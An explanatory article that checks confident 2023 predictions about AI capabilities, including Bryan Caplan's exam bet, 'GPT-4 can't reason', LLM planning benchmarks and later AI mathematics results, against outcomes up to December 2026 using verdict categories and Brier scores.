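# How confident 2023 claims about what AI could and could not do turned out

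## What was being argued in 2023, and how a claim can be checked

In 2023, well-known AI researchers, company heads and commentators made many public predictions about what AI systems would soon do or would never do. Most concerned large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind the chatbot ChatGPT. As of December 2026, there are enough test results and products to check many of these predictions. Checking them is still difficult, mainly because people who make confident claims rarely say what would prove them wrong.

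### The arguments of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) admitted that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that fixing this would be challenging. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) states that it scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers, where the older GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also warned in the report that GPT-4 invents facts and makes reasoning errors, so people on either side of that spring's arguments about AI could quote from it.

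On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it has since collected 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, signed it. Yann LeCun, another of those pioneers and then chief AI scientist at Meta, opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng guessed that human-level AI might take another 30 to 50 years. LeCun thought it would come in the next few decades, and that people were mistaking ChatGPT's fluency for intelligence.

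Two days after the letter, New York University held a debate on whether a language model needs sensory grounding, a link between its words and things seen, heard or touched. *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, the announcement from the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, lists LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning as answering yes, and David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan as answering no. Chalmers (2023) held in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* that a system without senses could think about mathematics or about itself, but could only partly understand redness or how to ride a bike. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey of 480 language-technology researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand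 language in some non-trivial sense; 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, one that could end human civilisation. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Audience support for the motion went from 67% before the debate to 64% after it. The speakers' views of the danger depended heavily on guesses about what AI would be able to do, and how soon. In interviews recorded beforehand by The Hub, a Canadian outlet, Tegmark said that many people expected superhuman AI within two years, or even one. Bengio said that the missing ingredients might take a few years or might take decades. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would become autonomous enough in the near future to replace people in everything they do. LeCun bet that LLMs of the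 current type would disappear within five years.

### The technical terms

An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, that learns from text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of this learning, the network guesses the next token in existing text, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely next time. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added a later stage in which people ranked different answers and further training made the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred.

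Autoregressive LLMs write one token at a time, with each token depending on all the text before it. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an online essay, stresses that no separate internal state carries over between steps. At each step, the model has to work out any plan or concept again from the text so far.

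A reasoning model is an LLM that has had further training, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good answers), to write out long intermediate work before it answers. The public first got access to one in September 2024. The intermediate work can be so long that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro hit its limit of 65,536 tokens on some problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). Reasoning models still produce one token after another, so they could count either as the thing that the sceptics of 2023 said would never work or as the replacement they were asking for, depending on what each sceptic said.

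Scaling means improving models by giving them more parameters, more data and more computation. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI fitted a curve to much smaller models,

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the computation spent on training, L is the model's error at predicting text, and c is a floor below which the error cannot fall. The small models had used between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the curve still gave GPT-4's final error accurately. Error at predicting text is a long way from a list of abilities, though. OpenAI could also forecast how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, but wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

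A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A system can score well on a benchmark without having the skill it is meant to test. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of following arguments. Other researchers then noticed that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they rewrote the items to remove the clue, BERT's performance fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

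A test score can also mislead because of contamination, which means that the test questions or their answers were already in the training data. OpenAI described checking for this by scoring each exam again without the questions that were in GPT-4's training data and reporting the lower score. But it published almost nothing about that data, so nobody outside the company could repeat the check. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on LLMs in legal practice, raises the worry about contamination for the bar exam, but it is not quite right to complain that OpenAI's documentation leaves out whether anyone checked.

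### Subject, test and date

To judge whether a claim was right or wrong, a reader needs to know its subject, its test and its date. The subject may be GPT-4, every autoregressive LLM, or all AI, and these are very different claims. The test is the observation that would count for or against the claim. The date is the deadline for something predicted to happen, or the period during which something is predicted not to happen.

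"LLMs cannot plan" is a short form of a claim that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati made well known. Planning, in the technical sense, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as loading a parcel, driving the truck and unloading. Corrêa and colleagues wrote 360 new planning tasks, many of them much harder than the usual ones, and gave them to several LLMs, which had no tools to use. A separate program checked every plan. For comparison, they also ran the best conventional planners, which are programs built only for planning.

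| "LLMs cannot plan", read as | Results from Corrêa and colleagues | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The LLMs of 2023 cannot solve hard planning tasks | GPT-3.5 solved 0 of 360. The study left out GPT-4, but its successor GPT-4.1 solved only 20 | Held |
| No LLM will ever plan as well as a conventional planner | GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 245. The best conventional planner solved 234 | Failed |
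| LLMs cannot plan when the names in a task mean nothing | With random strings for names, GPT-4.1 solved 0, GPT-5 152 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 231 | Failed |
| LLMs cannot guarantee that a plan is valid | They offer no such guarantee, and the researchers had to throw out the invalid plans | Held |

A reasonable person could have meant any of the four. Most of the ambiguity comes from "cannot", which can mean "can't at the moment" or "can't in principle". The guarantee in the last row matters a good deal if the plan is for a factory, and less if somebody can easily check the plan afterwards. Even a planner that offers a guarantee may fail to find a plan. The best conventional planner, given half an hour for each task, left 126 tasks unsolved.

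The fairest rule seems to be to interpret a claim as closely as possible to what the speaker said at the time, including the sentences around the famous one. GPT-5's success at a task doesn't refute a claim that GPT-4 couldn't do it, but any LLM's success refutes a claim that no LLM ever would. Optimists likewise can't reinterpret "AI will do this job" as "AI will help with this job" after the predicted date has passed.

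### Verdicts and kinds of argument

Each of the ten cases below gets one of five verdicts. A claim has *held* if the results up to December 2026 agree with it, and *failed* if they contradict it. It is *mixed* if it had several parts and they turned out differently. OpenAI's claim about the bar exam is mixed because GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 is a pass, but its claimed rank among test takers is doubtful. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July, and at the 45th among those who qualified as attorneys.

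A claim is *not yet due* if its date hasn't arrived, as with LeCun's five-year bet, which runs until June 2028. It is *untestable* if no observation could settle it. Chalmers distinguished behaving as if one understands, which a test can measure, from experiencing understanding, which no current test can measure. When asked whether today's LLMs understand, he replied "mu", a Zen word for refusing the question.

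A claim that something will never happen can be proved wrong on any day but can never be finally confirmed, so "held" can only mean "held so far". A claim that something will happen by 2026 can succeed early but can't fail until the date arrives. If it comes true a year late, it has still failed, at least where the date was part of what made the claim interesting.

It also helps to know what kind of argument supported a claim, because a bad argument can reach a true conclusion. OpenAI admitted at launch that ChatGPT made false statements, now usually called hallucinations. Arguments about them can illustrate all five kinds (the wordings here are invented).

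- "ChatGPT makes things up" is a *report of a present failure*. Anyone could check it that afternoon, and it implies nothing about later models.
- "Chatbots will keep making things up, since every one so far has" is an *extrapolation from failure*.
- "They have to make things up, because they only pick likely words" is an *argument from architecture*: it says that the way a system works or learns rules something out. LeCun argued like this in lecture slides, where LeCun (2024) called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" unless someone redesigns them.
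- "The error rate has halved every year, so in three years it will hardly matter" is an *extrapolation from trend*.
- "Our next model will have solved this by Christmas", from the head of the company that sells it, is a *developer's dated promise*. The speaker knows things that outsiders don't and has some control over the outcome, but also has a product to sell.

Real claims are often harder to classify. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported in December 2022 that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and that one of its top two choices was right 71% of the time. The paper concluded that an LLM would pass this part of the exam "in the near future". That resembles an extrapolation from a trend, but it relies on a single model that came close to passing, and it gives no specific date. Three months later, OpenAI reported that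 GPT-4 had passed the whole exam.

### Scoring a probability

Some forecasters attach probabilities to their claims, which allows a finer assessment of their accuracy. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Measuring this takes a lot of forecasts, and good calibration doesn't guarantee useful ones. Someone who gives every event the same probability, equal to the average rate at which the events happen, can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which events are more likely.

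The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, works on single forecasts and averages over many. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

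Suppose one person gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 30%, and it happens. Their scores are (0.02 − 1)², or 0.96, and (0.30 − 1)², or 0.49. Both thought the event unlikely, but the more confident forecaster's penalty is about twice as large. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are 0.0004 and 0.09, and the more confident forecaster does better.

Which forecaster scores better over ten such events depends on how many come true. If one does, the person who always said 2% averages 0.096 and the person who always said 30% averages 0.13. If two do, the averages are 0.19 and 0.17, so the person who said 30% does better. Saying 2% is therefore a good policy for someone who is wrong that rarely, and one bad miss doesn't show that they are wrong more often.

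### What the checking cannot do

Famous claims are not a random sample. Portside's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, a repost of a Vox article from 2024, argues that sceptics and enthusiasts are both far too sure of themselves. Its author bookmarks confident statements that LLMs can't do some complex reasoning task, and reasonably often finds that a leading model already can. This is a good habit, but it leaves out hedged statements, such as Bengio's that it might take a few years or might take decades. The ten cases have the same problem, because people tend to remember predictions that were bold or wrong, so the proportion that failed can't be taken as the failure rate for everything experts said in 2023.

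Hindsight can also distort the check, because someone who knows how things turned out can easily pick the reading of a claim that makes the speaker look foolish or wise. Memory doesn't help much either. In the interviews before the Munk Debate, Tegmark said that three years earlier most AI researchers had thought mastering language was decades away, while LeCun said that progress over the same few years was not particularly surprising to people in research. Writing down the subject, test and date from the original wording reduces the effect of hindsight but doesn't remove it, because the person checking still knows the result.

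Most of the claims also came without a probability, and the numbers that did circulate could be attached to the wrong statement. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, at first listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for superhuman AI arriving at all and came from a show of hands at a workshop. LeCun's "my bet is" could mean 55% or 95%. If the bet fails in 2028, a 55% forecast would score 0.30 and a 95% forecast would score 0.90.

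## Bryan Caplan's bet that AI would not earn As on his exams

In January 2023, after giving ChatGPT a D on one of his midterms, the economist Bryan Caplan bet $500 that AI would still not be getting As on his exams six years later. His claim is easier to check than most from that year because he specified a test and a date. Within three months, GPT-4 had earned an A on the same midterm.

### The D and the bet

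Caplan, who teaches at George Mason University, kept hearing from friends how good ChatGPT was. One of them, the economist Alex Tabarrok, said that AIs could already beat most economics students. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*, Caplan describes testing this on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics, for which he already had an answer key and a curve. He expected a C-, the grade he normally gives students who repeat slogans without understanding much. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, which was a D on a curve where 60 earned an A.

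Caplan decided that Tabarrok was wrong, and suspected that AI enthusiasts had been showing off only the best output. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered that this was like calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan replied that ChatGPT wasn't amazing "for now". Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, was as surprised as Aaronson. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett points out that ten years earlier a computer could hardly give a coherent answer to an economics question. He offered Caplan a bet.

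Caplan's *AI Bet!* sets out the terms. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as if it were one of his students. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five. If he thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept, who can replace that exam with an older one. If the referee rejects more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

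Barnett paid his $500 in January 2023, so Caplan holds it until the bet ends. Each side stakes $500, and the terms describe these amounts as already adjusted for expected inflation but don't include the calculation. If Barnett wins, he presumably gets back his own $500 as well as Caplan's, since otherwise he would have nothing to gain.

Caplan's main reason was that, by his estimate, at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that nothing is as important as it seems while you are thinking about it, and wrote that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria".

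### Two As by early April

After GPT-4 came out in March, a reader named Collin Gray gave it the same midterm. Caplan scored its answers 73 out of 100 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Barnett ran the exam separately, tried to copy Caplan's strict marking, and scored the answers 66, also an A.

| Question (points available) | ChatGPT, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, separate run marked by Barnett |
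|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labour (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Krugman on job losses (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Landsburg on open borders (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and staying in education (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Immigration and productivity (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
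| Total (100) | 31 | 73 | 66 |

A question about the economist Paul Krugman shows the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-4. It quotes his remark that productivity growth in one sector can easily reduce employment there, and asks students to explain whether it is true that he considers this a market failure that justifies regulation. He doesn't, because he argues that employment rises in other sectors and people end up better off overall. ChatGPT answered "true" and more or less repeated the false statement as Krugman's opinion. GPT-4 answered "false" and explained that Krugman treats such job losses as a natural result of technological progress. Caplan gave it full marks, which looks generous because the answer left out the new jobs in other sectors. The answer in Barnett's run did mention new jobs, but he gave it only 7.

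A model could answer that question from memorized writing about Krugman. Without the two questions about what an author said, GPT-4 still earned 53 of 80 points from Caplan, or 66%. Its mistakes were also ordinary. On the mechanics question, Caplan wanted students to see that licensing reduces the supply of mechanics and so must raise their wages, but GPT-4 answered that wages might not rise. One of Barnett's readers thought this answer was reasonable, because a licence that is very easy to get might not reduce the supply.

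GPT-4 also answered the credit market question differently in the two runs, "false" for Caplan and "true" for Barnett, so luck plays some part in the result when each exam allows only one attempt.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his January post, which had put the questions and model answers online. Friends assured him that GPT-4 had no new training data, but he wasn't fully convinced, so he gave it the midterm from a course he had never taught before. Caplan (2023) published the result on 3 April in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, calling it "the real deal." GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the top score in the class, and 50 was enough for an A.

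Some of his readers thought the marking rewarded agreement with his politics. One question asked whether a charity-minded person should fund an experiment with a universal basic income, and GPT-4 lost points partly for failing to say that the experiment's real use would be to convince believers that the policy is misguided. The complaint seems fair, but such a bias would have lowered GPT-4's score. Caplan also had a reason to mark harshly, because he stood to lose $500 by giving As.

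Another economist got a different result. *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023), a blog post from the same week, reports that ChatGPT did surprisingly badly on an exam. The examiner had expected it to get at least a few things right. Readers recommended trying GPT-4, and one said it had solved a game theory problem that ChatGPT couldn't.

### What the $500 says about his confidence

If Caplan's chance of winning is q, his expected gain from an even-money bet is

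500q − 500(1 − q),

which is positive whenever q is above one half. So the bet shows that he thought he would probably win, and very little else. A person who was 51% sure would take it, and so would a person who was 99% sure. Because Barnett paid in advance, the threshold was actually a bit lower for Caplan. If the money can earn 2% a year above inflation for six years, Caplan comes out ahead with a 44% chance of winning, while Barnett needs 56%.

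Small stakes also weaken the evidence. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on a statistics blog, notes that people sometimes bet to make a point or for fun. Caplan had won 24 bets in a row, so he probably cared more about that record than about $500.

Caplan gave a better clue to his confidence after GPT-4's first A, when he wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams has a 50% chance of an A, and the exams are independent, the chance of five or more As is 7/64, or about 11%. On those numbers, he would have been about 89% sure of winning. After the A, he put his chance at 10% to 15%. If he does lose, an 11% forecast of a Barnett win gets a Brier score of 0.79, which is poor. But the 11% is reconstructed from a remark Caplan made in hindsight, and he never gave a probability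 in January.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, $5,000 if world output in any year up to the end of 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan gets $1,000. The bet is only good for Caplan if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, or about 83%, compared with 50% for a bet with equal stakes.

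### Why a good bettor got this one wrong

Three days after the second A, the Guardian interviewed Caplan under the headline *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023). In the comments on one of Caplan's posts at Econlib (2017), the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told doubters, "Bryan wins a lot of bets. It means something important." Caplan himself argued, and repeated on Econlib when he had won 20 out of 20 bets, that anyone can win one bet by luck, but a long unbroken run almost certainly takes superior knowledge and judgment.

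His winning streak is weaker evidence of how he would do on hard questions. Someone with a 90% chance of winning each bet would win 24 in a row only about 8% of the time. With a 97% chance, they would do so nearly half the time, so most of his bets were probably very safe. Several of Caplan's readers have suspected this. They also recall that he only narrowly won a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the EU before 2020, because Britain left about 30 days after the deadline.

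In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan explains his record by saying that popular opinions on interesting questions tend to be "innumerate and paranoid". Betting against excited people is a good strategy when they have only their excitement to go on. But a person who offers a bet may know something the other side doesn't, and Barnett studied AI trends for a living.

Caplan's 95% base rate has two problems. He gave no list or count of technologies, so nobody can check the figure. More importantly, it is about whether new technologies live up to their promoters' promises, and AI could have disappointed investors while still getting As on Caplan's economics exams.

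The natural comparison for Caplan's bet is with earlier forecasts of how AI would do on tests. *AI forecasting two years in* describes forecasts that its author commissioned in 2021 for two well-known benchmarks, one of competition mathematics and one of multiple-choice questions from high school to postgraduate level. When the first results came due in 2022, the actual scores were far higher than the forecasters had thought likely. One round of forecasts would not have justified much confidence by itself, but the result was evidence against Caplan's 95%, and it was available half a year before he made the bet.

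One of Caplan's readers objected more generally that a person who always predicts "no" will be right 95% of the time but will miss every technology that matters until it is too obvious to ignore. Another reader expected AI to be extremely useful but wasn't sure about taking Barnett's side of the bet, because passing exams has little economic value and companies might not train AI to do it.

In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had bet against people who thought extremely dangerous AI might be only three to seven years away. Barnett conceded that bet on 16 March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, and Besiroglu conceded in December.

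### Where the bet stands

Caplan wrote in March 2023, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He refused to concede, partly because he might still win by luck and partly because high inflation was shrinking the real value of what he would have to repay. One of his readers objected that the terms already covered inflation, but they covered only expected inflation, so Barnett would lose money in real terms if inflation was higher than expected.

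Caplan still changed his opinion of the technology quickly. In May 2023, the blog post *How will AI change Education and Computer Science?* (2023) quoted his new prediction that unsupervised schoolwork would become optional or a farce, and that exams would too unless students sat them in person. The prediction has held up well. Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, reports that when a Brown University professor let students take his advanced economics midterm at home, the average rose to 96, from between the 60s and the 80s in earlier years. The only explanation he could think of was massive cheating with AI.

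As of early December 2026, the bet appears to still be open. Caplan has not publicly conceded, and neither man has announced a settlement or a formal test on six exams. Both graded exams received As, but Barnett needs five. Caplan writes in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". In early 2025, traders on the forecasting site Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to a figure listed beside the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

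Even 7% now looks high. By late 2026 economists were arguing about whether AI could replace their staff, a much higher bar than passing a midterm. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) defends his statement that, if he were running the White House Council of Economic Advisers again, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" pick AI systems over 20 staff members who had PhDs or were working toward one. Many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed.

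Caplan is now sceptical that AI will transform the economy quickly. He expects it to take decades to have its full effect, like electricity or the internet. His base rate fits that question better than it fitted an exam. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) accepts that AI has developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he still scoffs at the idea that it will cause human extinction.

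The bet is *not yet due*, although Barnett will almost certainly win if anyone runs the test. Caplan's doubt that amazing results were coming soon *failed*, by his own account in about three months. He had extrapolated from a single D and assumed, based on how often hype had proved unfounded, that the next model wouldn't be much better.

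## "GPT-4 can't reason"

Four months after GPT-4 earned its first As from Caplan, *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) called the model "utterly incapable of reasoning." Konstantine Arkoudas, who works at Dyania Health and co-wrote a textbook on proof methods in computer science, made this claim only about GPT-4. Others said that LLMs can't reason at all, which became very hard to defend after November 2026, when a mathematician working with an LLM proved the Riemann hypothesis.

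### The 21 problems

Arkoudas defines reasoning as drawing conclusions from given information and, more importantly, justifying them. He concentrates on deduction, where the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. Each step in a deductive proof follows from earlier ones by a rule that never leads from something true to something false. By this definition, a system has to reach the right answer for the right reasons, so Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to explain its answers and pressed it when an explanation was wrong.

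He made up most of his 21 problems and altered the rest so that GPT-4 would be less likely to recognise them. The problems include simple arithmetic, counting, telling left from right, scheduling, and proving that a small compiler works correctly. By his account, GPT-4 solved none of them.

One strange failure came when Arkoudas asked GPT-4 for an example in which P implies Q, P is true of some object, and Q is false of it. No such example exists, because if P implies Q, then Q is true of everything P is true of. GPT-4 generated an answer in which P was "even", Q was "positive", and the object was −2. The answer included the observation that some even numbers are negative, so P doesn't imply Q, followed by the claim that the example met all the conditions.

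### Was Mable alive at noon?

In another problem, Mable had a heart rate of 75 at 9 AM and a blood pressure of 120/80 at 7 PM, and she died at 11 PM. Arkoudas asked whether she was alive at noon.

The two measurements show that Mable was alive at 9 AM and at 7 PM. The unstated premise is that dead people stay dead. If she had been dead at noon, she would still have been dead at 7 PM, when she had a normal blood pressure. So she was alive at noon.

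GPT-4 correctly said that both measurements showed she was alive when they were taken. But it said nobody could be certain she was alive at noon without more information about her condition at noon, or between 7 PM and 11 PM, and it recommended consulting a healthcare professional. Nothing that happened after 7 PM could affect the answer.

Other people didn't always get the same results. On the forum Hacker News, the commenter owenversteeg tried five of the problems, including Mable's, and reported that GPT-4 got all five right. It then failed a sixth, a well-known card puzzle. A second commenter asked about Mable and got roughly the same answer Arkoudas had. After this commenter told GPT-4 that it was an assistant that is good at reasoning, it answered that she was presumably alive, though not with absolute certainty. A third commenter asked it ten times to count 27 negation signs, and it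 was right three times.

One run of a problem is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would fail it. Arkoudas wrote that the errors tended to recur, but he gave no failure rates and didn't say which version of GPT-4 he used. OpenAI kept changing the version in ChatGPT during those months.

Arkoudas rejects two readings of "GPT-4 can reason". The stronger one is that it reasons well enough to be a ready-made component in science, medicine or engineering. His evidence against this is good, since a system that sometimes can't work out whether Mable was alive is too unreliable for hospital software. The weaker reading is that GPT-4 reasons as well as an average person. He didn't test any people on the problems, and according to owenversteeg, fewer than 10% of the students in the original study of the card puzzle solved it. Arkoudas answers that testing untrained people is like judging human singing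 by how people sing in the shower. That may be fair, but then he shouldn't use the average person as the standard.

His claim about GPT-4 is *mixed*. He was right that it couldn't reason reliably, but "utterly incapable" goes further than his evidence.

### Pennies and long multiplication

A few months earlier, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who studies common sense in AI, had written in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* that as of May 2023 no AI could reliably solve elementary word problems. In one of his examples, George has seven pennies, a dime and three quarters, and Harriet has four pennies and four quarters. George gives Harriet 31 cents in exact change, and she then gives him half of her pennies. The task is to work out how much money George has at the end.

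George starts with 92 cents. He can make 31 cents only with a quarter and six pennies, and giving those to Harriet leaves him with 61 cents and her with ten pennies. She gives five back, so he has 66 cents. The arithmetic is trivial, but Davis's point was that the solver also has to know how giving works, for example that George no longer has a coin after he gives it away.

Davis also argued that because LLMs produce one word at a time, they can't plan what to say or go back and correct a mistake. He had asked Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, to prove Fermat's little theorem. The theorem says that if p is a prime number and a isn't divisible by p, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Bing Chat's proof arrived at a remainder of 2 and ended with a statement that the proof was complete.

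Nouha Dziri and colleagues offered an explanation for such failures in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They studied tasks with many dependent steps, such as multiplying numbers with several digits. They proposed that an LLM matches fragments of a calculation to fragments in its training data, without necessarily learning the general method. If so, it should do well on short problems and badly on long ones, which need combinations that were not in that data.

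Two of GPT-4's mistakes from that August fit the theory, though two examples don't prove much. GPT-4 gave Arkoudas 1,996,025 for 1405 × 1421, and gave a Hacker News commenter 4,076,992 for 1728 × 2359. The correct answers are 1,996,505 and 4,076,352, so only the hundreds and tens digits were wrong in each case. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a good approximation gives the first few. The digits in between are harder because they require carrying through several steps.

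### What people concluded from the failures

These claims were mostly accurate about what AI couldn't do in 2023. Davis's statement held up because he gave it a date and said "reliably". The predictions that people drew from such failures have to be judged separately.

Arkoudas thought that only testing could settle whether LLMs in general can reason. He noted that no LLM will ever solve every reasoning problem, since no algorithm can, but accepted that people can't either. He still found it "implausible" that an LLM-based system would ever reason as well as a well-trained engineer of average intelligence. One of his reasons was that people don't seem to solve problems by predicting the next token. They explore, experiment, and make and refute conjectures. He held this argument from architecture fairly loosely.

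He was less careful when writing about the dangers of AI. He wrote that it was "comically premature" to want policies that protect humanity from the most advanced system or its descendants when that system couldn't tell left from right. This was a rather extreme extrapolation from failure, since GPT-4's mistake about left and right is very little evidence of what its descendants will be like.

Some readers also took the paper as a guide to the near future. *LLMs can't reason?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, warned against "naive confidence" that anyone had solved the problem of reasoning or soon would.

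Two of the predictions have held up much better. Davis wrote that it wasn't clear whether trouble with word problems would matter for AI in pure mathematical research. His uncertainty was justified, since the two abilities turned out to be quite separate. Arkoudas wrote that strict proof checking would become more important if LLMs kept getting better at reasoning. He suggested that LLMs could write their arguments in a formal notation for a program to check.

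### From o1 to the Riemann hypothesis

Nobody appears to have published a systematic rerun of Arkoudas's 21 problems on later models. The closest substitute is probably a set of 105 science and mathematics problems that Davis and Scott Aaronson gave to GPT-4 in August 2023, when it had access to either the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha or a tool for running code. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, the first public reasoning model.

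| Completely correct answers | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 running code | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis's numerical problems (32) | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Davis's problems without calculation (53) | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Aaronson's numerical problems (20) | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| Total (105) | 47 | 53 | 90 |

The 90 may be slightly too high, because Davis describes mistakes in three answers that aren't on his list of wrong ones. The problems and answers had also been online for a year, though he doubted that this explained much of the improvement. He compared o1-preview to a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and Wikipedia. It was still weak at spatial reasoning. When asked what an astronaut on the far side of the moon would see during an eclipse, it gave the same answers as for an astronaut on the near side, even though the moon would be in the way. It correctly answered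 that 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* lists among the puzzles that earlier models had got wrong.

Davis was right that an LLM can't erase a word it has already produced, but his argument didn't allow for a model that could write down a wrong step, detect it, and try again before giving its answer, as reasoning models can.

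In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

AI systems then moved from Olympiad problems, which have known solutions, to unsolved ones. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, by the count in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is extremely hard to get even slightly better approximations than the standard methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, complained that the paper was horribly written, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with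 a noise test." It is hard to see how a system could do this by matching fragments of calculations it had already seen, unless the fragments are so small that mathematicians do the same thing.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points are closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

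The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop Lean and its main mathematical library, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis, compiles, and proves exactly that statement. Several independent checking programs then accepted the proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) made fun of a 2021 nickname for LLMs, and Aaronson had to add a note for the many readers who thought he was using it seriously.

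The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but objected that AI hadn't done it alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. That is a good reason not to give Claude all the credit, but a weaker reason to doubt that Claude reasoned, since a doctoral student with a very good supervisor also reasons. Human guidance also explains much less of OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

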